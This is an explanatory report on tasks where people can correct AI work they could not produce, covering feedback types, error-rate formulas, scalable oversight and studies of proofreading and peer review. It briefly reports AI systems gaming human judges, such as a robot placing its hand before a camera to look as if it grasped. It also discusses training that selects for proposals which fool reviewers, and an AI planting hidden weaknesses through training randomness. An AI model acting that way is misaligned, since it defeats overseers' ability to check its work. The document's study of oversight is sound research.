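# Tasks where people can fix an AI's work but could not do it themselves

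## What it means to fix work one could not have done

On some tasks, people can fix work they could not have done themselves. This ability matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems now do a good deal of work that the people responsible for it could not do, and someone still has to deal with the mistakes.

Suppose an AI system writes a 60-line program that plans a week of routes for a delivery van. The program stores the week in seven slots, numbered 0 to 6 because most programming languages start counting at zero. A loop (a block of instructions that the computer repeats) prints the route for each day, but it counts from 0 to 7. There is no slot 7, so the program crashes. A reader who could not have written the program notices that the loop counts eight days instead of seven. She changes the 7 to a 6, and the program runs.

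To make the repair, she had to know how many days a week has and where the count starts, but not how to search through millions of possible routes for a short one. So she also doesn't know whether the routes are any good. If the program's search leaves out half the streets in town, her repair won't fix that.

### Four kinds of feedback

People can tell an AI system what they want in several ways, some of which require more ability than others. A *demonstration* is a correct solution that a person writes from scratch for a model to imitate. For the van, that means writing sixty working lines. A *comparison* is a judgment that one output is better than another. The reader could run two programs and pick the one with the shorter routes, without opening either. A *critique* is a statement of what is wrong that doesn't include the fix, such as "the loop runs a day too long". A *correction* is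 a change to the output that removes a flaw. The reader can make it by hand, typing the 6 herself, or by instruction, telling the AI to stop the loop at 6.

Critiques are similar to corrections by instruction, but differ in who works out the repair. In a summarizing example from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), the task is to describe the setting of a story, and the answer places it in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. Writing a new answer, with the kingdom now "in the video game Minecraft", is a separate task. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) argue in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* that even without the repair, a critique conveys more per judgment than a comparison, which shows which summary is better but not why.

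*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes corrections from demonstrations. A demonstration comes from an expert who acts as well as possible, and it does not depend on anything the AI has done. A correction starts from a stretch of the AI's behavior, ξ, and adds a change, Δξ, such that ξ + Δξ is better than ξ. The result need not be the best available, or even good. This report uses *correction* a little more strictly, since the change must remove a flaw, but it can still leave other flaws. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a corrector reacts to behavior they can see, whereas a demonstrator has to imagine it.

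An older model of correction puts a number on how much each one helps. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, consider a system that presents a result y, such as a list of search results, to a user who returns an improved version ȳ. Write U for how useful a result is to the user and y\* for the best possible result. The user's feedback has quality α if

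U(ȳ) − U(y) ≥ α (U(y\*) − U(y)).

With α = 0.1, every correction closes at least a tenth of the distance to the best result, y\*. The user never has to know y\*, and Shivaswamy and Joachims meant the model to cover people who could not produce it. They also added a term for corrections that fall short of this standard or make the result worse. In a study of 16 students searching the web, they moved the results that a student had clicked to the top of the list. The new order was better than the search engine's on about 60 percent of queries and worse on about 10 percent. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) extends the model to problems where even an expert can make only small, local improvements.

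### Two tests for a repair-only task

A *repair-only task* is one on which a person can repair a flawed draft but could not produce a correct solution from scratch. Because a single fix could be luck, showing that a task is repair-only requires counting the person's successes over many examples, some started from a blank page and others from an AI's draft.

The count has to pass two tests. Under the attempt test, the person's corrected drafts must be right more often than the person's own attempts. Under the draft test, they must be right more often than the same drafts were before correction. For example, the count passes both tests if the person solves 5 problems in 100 alone, the AI's drafts are right 60 times in 100, and the drafts are right 70 times in 100 after the person corrects them.

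Suppose the corrected drafts are right only 60 times in 100, the same as if the person had accepted every draft unread. The person still beats their own score of 5 by 55 points, but the whole gain came from the AI. If the corrected drafts were right 55 times in 100, the person's changes would have made them worse overall, yet the result would still be far above 5. A person who fails the draft test therefore adds nothing, even if they pass the attempt test, because anyone with access to an AI better than themselves can pass the attempt test by accepting its drafts.

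To be repair-only, a task must pass both tests, and the person's own attempts at it must nearly always fail. It is ordinary editing if, for example, a good programmer who can write 90 correct programs in 100 receives drafts of which 80 in 100 are correct and raises that to 95.

Research on human-AI teams uses the same two comparisons. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) calls it "human augmentation" when a team beats the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" when it beats both the person alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on generative AI. They found that teams beat people working alone by about half a standard deviation (0.53), but did worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.35 of a standard deviation. The averages don't show how well people correct drafts, because the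 pool covers every sort of collaboration and results vary widely between experiments. They do show how easily a study can overstate the human contribution. Only 171 of the effects came with a measurement of the AI working alone, which the draft test requires.

### Counting what the person fixes

The two tests give a verdict on the finished draft. To see where a correction succeeds or fails, it helps to count flaws. The *detection rate*, d, is the share of the flaws that the person finds. The *repair rate*, r, is the share of the flaws found that the person repairs correctly. The *correction rate*, c, is the share of all flaws that the person both finds and repairs:

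c = d × r.

People also introduce flaws of their own, by botching a repair or "fixing" something that was right. If the draft starts with e flaws and the person adds n, the *residual errors*, meaning the flaws still in the output at the end, number

e(1 − c) + n.

Suppose a long program has 20 flaws (e = 20) and a reader finds 12 of them, so d = 0.6. She repairs 9 of those 12 correctly, so r = 0.75 and c = 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. She also breaks 2 things that had worked (n = 2), so the program now has 20 − 9 + 2 = 13 flaws. She has improved it because she removed more flaws than she added. In general, a person lowers the number of flaws only when e × c is larger than n.

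But a program with 13 flaws is still broken, and it earns no credit on the draft test. If a draft has three flaws, and the person has a 45 percent chance of removing each one independently, the chance of removing all three is 0.45³, or about 9 percent. If the draft has only one flaw, the chance is 45 percent. Partial skill therefore helps most with a *near-miss flaw*, a small local fault in an otherwise correct solution, like the loop in the van program.

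Because c is a product, a weakness in finding errors lowers it as much as an equal weakness in repairing them. A simulation of errors in American food-assistance payments, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), illustrates this. An AI system flags suspicious cases and human reviewers correct them, and both rates start at an assumed 80 percent. When reviewers rely on the flags alone, 17 jurisdictions reach the error target if detection drops to 60 percent, and 17 also reach it if correction drops to 60 percent instead. Raising either rate from 80 to 100 percent brings the number to 21. These rates apply only to types of error the AI can detect. For any other type, d is zero, so c is zero however well the reviewers repair errors.

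People may catch only a small share of an AI's errors. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with several AI agents that ran X-ray measurements on materials. The person caught 12 percent of one group of agents' errors in two of the experiments and 26 percent in a third. The person also introduced some errors, mostly slips, misread statuses and poor estimates. Some of the catches were still valuable. For example, the person noticed that the measurement positions kept landing on a grid of 0.05 millimeters although the settings allowed steps of 0.01, and an agent then found and corrected the fault in the code.

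### Why AI training needs judges

The simplest way to teach a model a task is to have it imitate people performing the task, which works as long as somebody can perform it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) points out that demonstrations require a person who knows roughly the best way to do the task, and that a model trained to imitate that person will not usually end up far above human level. To give feedback on the model's own attempts, a person needs only to recognize good work, so people who can judge the task but not perform it can also teach the model.

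In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, people rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model is trained to score well with the second. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) states that when RLHF works, it works because good behavior is easier to identify than to demonstrate, an assumption that holds for many tasks but not for others.

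The classic example comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip and land upright. Nobody could demonstrate the movement, because people don't have a body like Hopper's. Instead, a person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that came closer to a backflip. A neural network learned from these choices to predict a reward, or score, that was higher for the sort of clip the person picked. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted Hopper's movements by trial and error to raise that score, and the person then compared clips of the new movements. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, Hopper could do a backflip, land upright, and repeat it.

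OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes the backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula by hand to score the movement, but it produced a less elegant flip. They judged the backflip clips themselves, so the result is weak evidence about what outsiders can do. On most of the other robot tasks, however, paid contractors compared the clips with only a sentence or two of instructions, and the robots learned nearly as well as they did from the true score.

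Judging a backflip requires much less of a person than repairing one. To correct a failed flip, a person would have to work out which joint should push harder and when, and the clips don't show the forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues didn't ask anyone to do this, and the algorithm found the repairs itself over about 70 hours of simulated practice. The backflip experiment therefore shows that people can steer work they cannot do, but it does not show whether they can fix it.

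Judges can also miss a flaw altogether, and people can't correct a flaw they don't notice. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people watching.

### Scalable oversight

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to keep human supervision accurate on work that people cannot judge well unaided. At first the concern was mostly about time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. A user could judge how well it had done by inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody has that long for every training example, so the training has to rely on signals that are easy to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. Later definitions focus on the supervisor's lack of skill. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight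 for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes research on ways for less capable systems to oversee more capable ones.

Correction is a natural candidate for this job. Once the AI does a task better than a person does, she has little left to teach it by demonstration, but she can still usefully correct its work for as long as she can pass the draft test. How much better the AI can get before she fails that test depends on how d, r and n change as the drafts improve, and the answer may differ a great deal between tasks such as writing a computer program and translating a text.

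Reviewers are also still short of time. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75 percent or more of their new code. They expect the volume of code to overwhelm human reviewers long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They found no documented case of a leading AI company using the scalable oversight methods from the research literature in production. When nobody reads a piece of code, people miss all its flaws, including those a reader could have fixed by changing a single character.

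## When checking and repairing need less skill than producing

The reader who changed a 7 to a 6 in the van program repaired something she could not have written. Her case alone doesn't show how common such tasks are or what makes them possible. For some mathematical problems, computer scientists can count the steps needed to produce, check and repair an answer, so they can say exactly when checking and repairing take fewer steps than producing.

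### Hard searches with easy checks

A person can find the two prime factors of 8,633 by trying to divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, until she reaches the twenty-fourth prime, 89. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. This difference in effort grows quickly as the numbers get longer. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes multiplying two primes of 1,000 digits each. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes a split second, but finding them is practically impossible.

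Factoring belongs to a large class of problems called NP. Roughly, a problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the problems that a computer can also solve that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that computers cannot solve some problems in NP that quickly, even though they can check the solutions.

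However, an error that is easy to detect is not always easy to repair. Suppose a draft gives the factors of 8,633 as 83 and 103. One multiplication gives 8,549, so the draft is wrong. But that result doesn't show that the correct factors are 89 and 97, so the person has to search for them as if she had no draft.

Some wrong Sudoku solutions, by contrast, are easy to repair. Every row, column and three-by-three box of the grid must contain the digits 1 to 9 once each. If a finished grid has a single wrong cell, exactly one row and one column contain a digit twice and lack another. The wrong cell is where they cross, and the missing digit belongs in it. Someone who could not have solved the puzzle can make that repair. But if the solver guessed wrong early on and filled in forty cells based on that guess, the person repairing the grid would have to solve much of the puzzle again.

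No method can make every wrong draft solution to a hard problem easy to repair. If one could, a person could write down any nonsense, repair it, and so solve the problem from scratch. People can therefore repair work they could not produce themselves only if the drafts already contain much of the solution.

### Freivalds' test

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To find each number in the product of two matrices A and B, one multiplies the numbers in a row of A by the matching numbers in a column of B and adds the results. If both matrices have n rows and n columns, the textbook method takes n³ multiplications. Freivalds' test checks a claimed product C with about 3n² multiplications.

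The test starts with a random list r of zeros and ones. The checker multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by r. If C is the product of A and B, the two results are always equal.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the draft C has 51 in place of 50. There are four possible choices of r:

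| r | A(Br) | Cr | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Yes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Yes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | No |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | No |

Half of the choices of r expose the error here, and at least half always do, whatever the size of the matrices and wherever the errors are. Each wrong entry of C has a column that corresponds to a position in r. Changing that position from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides by the size of the error, so the two sides cannot be equal for both values. The probability that ten independent rounds all miss a wrong product is therefore at most 1 in 1,024.

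The test saves no multiplications on two-by-two matrices. For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, computing the product by the textbook method takes a billion multiplications, while checking it with twenty rounds of the test takes about 60 million and misses an error less than once in a million times.

The test also helps with the repair. In the example, the two sides differ in their second number, so the error is in the second row of C. Recomputing that row gives 43 and 50, so the 51 should be 50. In the larger matrix, recomputing one row takes a million multiplications instead of a billion, but if every row contains an error, the repair takes as much work as starting again. The test can save the checker labor, but it doesn't reduce the skill required, because anyone who can recompute one row could compute the whole product, given time.

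### Correcting a program without being able to replace it

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a way to repair a program's answers that takes less skill than producing them. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains their method, which works on a program P that is supposed to compute a function f but gets it wrong on a fraction ε of the possible inputs. The person correcting P only runs it, without looking inside.

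The simplest version requires f to be linear, meaning that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. The arithmetic wraps around at some fixed number, like the hours on a clock. To find f(x), the corrector takes four steps:

1. Pick an input r at random.
2. Run P on x + r and on r.
3. Subtract the second answer from the first: P(x + r) − P(r).
4. Repeat with new random values of r, and keep the most common result.

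If P is right both times, the result is f(x + r) − f(r), which equals f(x) because f is linear. Because r is random, r and x + r are each equally likely to be any input. Each run therefore has a probability ε of hitting an input that P gets wrong, so the chance that at least one of the two runs is wrong is at most 2ε.

Suppose the inputs are the digits 0 to 9, only the last digit of any sum counts, and f multiplies by 3. P is right on nine inputs, but on 4 it always returns 5 instead of 2. With r = 3, the corrector computes P(7) − P(3) = 1 − 9 = −8, which wraps around to 2, the right answer. Two of the ten possible values of r, 0 and 4, give a wrong result, because each makes the corrector run P on the input 4. The chance of failure is therefore 0.2, or exactly 2ε.

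A single round would fail the draft test. P is right on 90 percent of inputs, but if the corrector replaced every answer with the result of one round, only 82 percent would be right on average, because she would spoil many correct answers. With a majority vote over 21 rounds, the chance of a wrong answer falls to about 0.1 percent on any input, including the one P always gets wrong. Rubinfeld and Rawangwong (2026) prove in *Lecture 12* that the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, where β is the chance of failure the corrector will accept.

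The corrector only adds, subtracts and counts votes, so she never multiplies by 3 and need not know that 3 is the number. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) gives a version for strings of n zeros and ones, in which the corrector recovers the right value without knowing which of 2ⁿ possible linear functions P is approximating. To exclude correctors that secretly compute f themselves, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also required the corrector's own work to take less time than any correct program for f would need, as Warmbrand explains, which makes this a repair-only task in a strict mathematical sense.

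It depends on two conditions. The first is that f has a known structure linking its value at one input to its values at others. Integer multiplication, polynomial multiplication and several other common functions have such a structure. A telephone directory has no such structure, so nobody can correct one person's number by looking up other people's.

The second condition is that P is right on most inputs. The guarantee holds when ε is below a quarter, because each round is then right more often than not. The errors can be anywhere, even where they would do the most damage, because the corrector's random choices spread the runs over all inputs. But if P always multiplied by 4 instead of 3, its answers would be consistent with each other and the vote would return the same wrong answers. To catch this, the corrector needs at least one fact about f, such as that the answer should go up by 3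 whenever the input goes up by 1.

She also needs evidence that ε is small, which she can get by checking on random inputs whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). But Rubinfeld and Rawangwong describe a function, due to Don Coppersmith, that differs from the nearest linear function on two thirds of its inputs and fails this check only two times in nine. If the failure rate is below two in nine, the share of inputs the program gets wrong is no higher than the failure rate.

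### Bounded and unbounded checks

*Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper on university mathematics teaching, separates bounded checks from unbounded ones. A bounded check has a fixed procedure that a person can carry out without redoing the work. For example, a student who could not have solved a differential equation can substitute a proposed solution into it and see whether the two sides match. Few tasks outside mathematics come with an equation that links the right answers to one another.

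An unbounded check has no such procedure. Osano's examples include deciding whether exponential growth is the right model for a population, or whether a step in a proof is valid or merely plausible. Checking the proof step becomes bounded if someone writes the proof in a formal language that a computer can check. Osano argues that unbounded checks take about as much competence as doing the work, and often more, since "a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid". Osano cites Selden and Selden, who found that undergraduates can be poor at telling whether an argument proves a theorem and may go by its format and symbols instead of its logic. That result shows that beginners struggle with one unbounded check, but showing that the check takes as much skill as writing the proof would require measuring how well the same students write proofs.

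Bounded checks also differ in how many wrong answers they can catch. Substituting a solution back into its equation shows whether it is right. Osano also counts as a bounded check confirming that a probability lies between 0 and 1, which catches an answer of 1.3 but misses a wrong answer of 0.4. A person who relies on checks like this may have a low detection rate even if she does every check perfectly.

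Many tasks need both kinds of check. The van program's user can tick off each street in town against the list of planned stops, a bounded check which would reveal that half the streets are missing. But there is no fixed procedure for deciding whether the program should aim for the shortest routes at all, since drivers also need breaks and customers have preferred hours.

### Is evaluation easier than generation?

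AI researchers disagree about how much real work is easier to check than to do. They care about the answer partly because some hope to hand AI safety research to AI systems, which is risky if people can't judge the results.

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that "evaluation is easier than generation" in many domains. Besides NP problems, Leike cites spectators who can tell which team is playing well without being able to play, and people who choose between smartphones they could not build. Leike also gives figures for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet two committees that judged the same papers agreed on 77 percent of decisions to accept or reject.

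The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5 percent of them on average. Committees can also agree because they missed the same flaw. Reviewers at such conferences mostly write similar papers themselves, so their agreement is not evidence about people who couldn't do the work.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the backflip experiment, similarly holds that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field of research and development. He argues that even a mediocre computer scientist can recognize an important new idea without being able to come up with one. For software, he says this holds provided that the checker can use the program and the author writes good tests and explains clearly what they did and why.

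John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that people get this intuition from problems that are unusually easy to check. The clearest example is NP, a class that includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Even if P and NP differ, that shows only that checking is easier than finding among problems that are easy to check. Wentworth suspects that everyday experience has the same bias, because people tend to delegate work whose results they can judge. On this view, reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error.

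Wentworth's counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can do it in one line, but no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops. The writer can choose a simple program that obviously stops, while the checker has to handle any program submitted.

Wentworth's other main argument is about the standard people check against. Software tools can prove that code meets a formal specification, but Wentworth argues that writing a precise enough specification is usually about as much work as writing the code. Non-experts may not know which requirements to state. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, observes that building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, whereas checking that it works properly is quick. That is true of some features, such as whether a visitor's photos load, but she can't see whether strangers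 are able to read her private messages and may never think to ask.

Even a reliable check may not show where the fault lies. Wentworth imagines an expensive product that works only if each of 100 workers does their part correctly. It fails at launch, so everyone knows something is wrong, but finding out whose part failed would be a large project in itself.

#### The replies

Christiano replied that a checker does not have to judge every piece of work, because she can send back what she cannot judge. If she asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches, she can ask for a taller one instead of measuring it. This is a good answer for someone deciding whether to accept work, but it helps less with correction, because she is then relying on the AI to produce a version she can judge.

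Christiano accepted that finding a security flaw can be extremely hard, since an attacker can hide it anywhere in a program. But confirming a flaw that someone else has pointed out is much easier, and an AI could point it out. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike makes the same argument about bugs in a large body of code. Another commenter objected that a person can confirm and fix one flaw after another without learning whether any are left. The AI's help may raise the detection rate, but it does not reveal the number of residual errors.

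Christiano then asked for an example of a security flaw that people find hard to confirm even after being shown it. He had looked at results from a contest for programs that appear innocent but do something malicious, and found that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice counterexamples if they existed, so not having seen any is weak evidence. Christiano replied that one can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and can settle doubtful cases by carrying out the attack.

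Christiano's position in this dispute is the stronger one for software, because an attack either works or fails. It is less convincing for unbounded checks, where nobody can run an equivalent test.

Training may also teach an AI to exploit the checker's weaknesses. In the discussion under *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter argued that if developers select for research proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, they also select for proposals that fool the reviewer. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike concedes part of this. He gives the example of a malicious AI that plants a hidden weakness in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it. Leike also grants that if code is too dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw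 hidden in it.

In a later comment about AI alignment research, Leike said it was unlikely that people can tell all good proposals from bad ones. But he was optimistic about a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at writing them.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth later suggested that Christiano's underlying belief is that checking is *easy*, a stronger claim than that it is *easier* than producing. Wentworth doubts that checking is easy even for household goods. For example, an awkwardly placed screen can give its user a sore neck hours later, and she may not connect the two. A researcher who sides with Christiano replied that hidden defects like this don't refute the claim that checking is easier, unless designing a better product from scratch would be easier than noticing them.

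When checking work is easier than producing it, a person may be able to improve work that she could not have done herself. But if checking is still hard, she will leave many of the flaws in place. The difficulty of checking probably also varies within a single field. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others, and expresses more hope about automating those.

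### The same gap inside language models

Language models are often better at checking answers than at producing them, a difference researchers call the generation–verification gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds. A computational gap is like the one between checking and solving an NP problem. An aesthetic gap is like that of a reader who can recognize great prose but can't write it. A factual gap appears when a model can confirm that Paris is the capital of France but fails to name the capital when asked.

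To study the factual gap, the researchers invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a disease that doesn't exist, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. The models learned to confirm the facts before they could produce them. When training continued on unrelated material, their ability to produce the facts fell sharply, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly. The researchers then retrained the models with new answers in place of the old. The models gave the new answer when asked the question, but accepted both answers when asked to check them. Such a model would be no help in correcting an outdated document.

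*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why longer chains of reasoning are easier to check than to produce. A model producing a solution has to find a sequence of deductions that leads from the premises to the conclusion, while a model checking one only has to test whether each deduction follows.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that models were better at judging whether a given solution was acceptable than at listing all the acceptable solutions, and their lists had omissions. This result is closer to Wentworth's point about specifications. The paper also discusses an earlier study that found the opposite pattern, with models better at writing the expected results for software tests than at telling which expected results were correct.

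These results are not evidence about how well people can oversee AI. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the factual gap is larger in language models partly because checking an answer takes only a "true" or "false", while producing one means choosing each word in turn, with a chance of error every time, which is not how people produce answers. The experiments also compare how well a model checks answers with how well the same model produces them, whereas a person overseeing an AI has to check the work of a system that may have much more knowledge than she does. When a model can confirm a fact it cannot recall, that fact was at least in its training data.

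## The stages of a correction, and what proofreading shows about them

In the 1980s Linda Flower, John Hayes and their colleagues asked people to think aloud while revising a text, and in 1986 and 1987 they published a model of the stages of revision. A reviser first *detects* that something is wrong. She may then *diagnose* the problem, which means recognizing it as a kind of problem she already knows. Next she decides whether to ignore it, put it off, look for more information, repair the passage locally, or rewrite it in new words. In a long text she also has to *locate* the flaw, because she can sense that an argument has gone wrong without knowing which sentence contains the mistake.

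### One sentence through every stage

Consider the sentence "Having eaten the poisoned bait, the farmer found the rat dead in the barn."

A reader who briefly pictures a farmer eating poison has detected a problem. She only had to understand the sentence and know that farmers don't usually eat rat bait. If she rereads the sentence, she can locate the problem where the opening phrase meets "the farmer".

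She needs some grammar to diagnose the error. The opening phrase has no subject, so readers assume that the farmer, the subject of the main clause, ate the bait. Grammarians call this a dangling modifier. A reader who knows the term probably also knows a standard remedy, which is to give the opening phrase its own subject: "After the rat had eaten the poisoned bait, the farmer found it dead in the barn." This repair is local because it leaves the rest of the sentence nearly unchanged.

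A reader who has never heard of dangling modifiers can still fix the sentence by working out what the writer must have meant and putting it in her own words: "The rat ate the poisoned bait and died in the barn, where the farmer found it." She has rewritten the sentence without diagnosing the problem. But she couldn't tell from the original where the rat died. A cat may have carried it into the barn after it died, so in fixing the modifier she may have introduced a factual error.

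A wrong diagnosis can be worse than none. If she decides that the sentence is too long and cuts "in the barn", she loses a detail and the sentence still reads as if the farmer eats the bait.

Readers also need different knowledge to detect different flaws. Hayes, Flower and colleagues matched reading skills to the problems each skill can reveal. A reader can find a misspelling just by recognizing words, but needs knowledge of the world to find a factual error, and an idea of who the audience is to notice that a text is too difficult for them.

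Children can often detect a problem before they can diagnose it. Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter had 90 students in grades four, six and eight stop after each sentence they wrote, choose one of eleven ready-made evaluations, explain the choice and pick a way to fix the sentence. Most of their evaluations were appropriate, but only the eighth graders usually gave an appropriate reason. Becker, in *A Review of Writing Model Research Based on Cognitive Processes*, reports that 74 percent of the children thought the routine made writing easier, but their revisions usually didn't improve the text.

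### Removing flaws without finding them

Becker also describes an experiment in which Flower and colleagues asked students, teachers and professional writers to turn a coach's letter to a colleague about college sports into a handout for first-year students. The researchers had planted problems in the letter. The expert writers detected only 58 percent of them, but 91 percent were gone from their finished handouts.

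At least 33 of every 100 problems therefore disappeared without the writer having detected them. A writer who throws out a bad paragraph also throws out any flaws in it that she hadn't noticed. The formula c = d × r applies when people remove only the flaws they find, as in local repairs, so it can't give a correction rate c higher than the detection rate d. The true difference may be smaller than 33 points, since people who think aloud don't mention everything they notice.

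Flower and colleagues suggested two reasons why the experts detected so few problems. Once a writer finds a problem that affects the whole text, she stops looking for others and works on fixing it. And when a passage has many problems, rewriting it is quicker than listing them. The students had more trouble detecting the planted problems, and they added many new ones when they tried to rewrite the letter. Becker explains that novices often choose to rewrite because it looks easier, without realizing how much they must plan and remember while writing new text.

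A person can skip diagnosis by rewriting a flawed passage, but only if she can write a correct one herself. On a repair-only task, by definition, she can't do that for the whole solution, though she may be able to for a small part. The reader of the van program could probably write a new line to print the name of each day, but she couldn't write a new search for short routes. If she thinks something is wrong with the search, she has to diagnose the problem or ask the AI to rewrite the search. The AI's new version may contain new flaws, so she has to check that too.

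### Spelling, meaning and familiarity

Some errors are visible in a single word. If the sentence about the rat ended "in the banr", a reader could find the mistake without reading the rest. If it ended "in the bran", she would need the rest of the sentence to notice that the word doesn't fit. If it ended "in the barn" but the farmer had found the rat in the cellar, she couldn't find the error however carefully she read the sentence.

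Elizabeth Schotter, Klinton Bicknell and colleagues (2014) compared readers' eye movements when they searched for misspellings that form nonwords, such as "trcak" for "track", and when they searched for those that form real words, such as "trial" for "trail". In both searches, readers lingered over rare words even more than they do in ordinary reading. When the errors were real words, readers also became more sensitive to how predictable each word was from its context. To check the spelling, they had to do more to understand the sentence.

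People can overlook errors of meaning even when they know the relevant fact. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson (1981) asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's. Moses fits the biblical setting well enough that readers don't stop to check the name.

People can leave errors in a text even when they know how to fix them. Carolyn Plumb, Earl Butterfield and colleagues (1994) asked high-school and college students to correct errors in written passages. The students often knew how to fix the errors they left, and would have corrected a large share if someone had pointed the errors out, but they detected a smaller share themselves.

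Familiarity with a text can make its errors harder or easier to detect. In *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading* (Daneman and Stainton, 1993), participants spent 30 minutes writing an essay on student life. Twenty minutes later, they proofread their own essay, another participant's essay they had never seen, or another participant's essay after reading an error-free version of it. The essays contained mistakes such as "The best part of student like is socializing."

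The participants found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar ones. But they found more errors in another person's essay if they had already read the correct version. Some familiarity therefore helped, presumably because they knew what the text was supposed to say. After a second experiment, in which participants waited two weeks before proofreading, Daneman and Stainton concluded that writers probably miss their own errors because they know the text extremely well, not because they wrote it.

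A person who corrects an AI's draft is usually reading it for the first time, so she avoids the author's disadvantage of already knowing the text. On a repair-only task, however, she lacks the benefit of having seen a correct version, since she can't produce one and may have nobody to ask.

### Errors planted in scientific manuscripts

Peer reviewers, who advise journals on whether to publish a manuscript, usually do similar research themselves. Two research groups measured how many flaws reviewers find by planting errors in papers and sending the papers to reviewers for a medical journal.

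In *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned reports commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding who had written the paper nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. They planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers. Each paper had between 418 and 522 reviewers, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

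| Paper | Major errors planted | Average number found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Second | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Third | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

Between papers, some reviewers received training, either face to face or from a self-taught package. The training helped only slightly. The error reviewers found most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. They were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

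These counts could understate what the reviewers noticed. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, wrote in *Times Higher Education* about sending a paper with eight deliberate errors to 300 reviewers, none of whom spotted more than five. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford and one of the 300, disputed his article in a letter. She had listed three fatal flaws, told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one. Greenhalgh suspects that many other reviewers also stopped early, as the expert writers did when they found a problem that affected the whole text.

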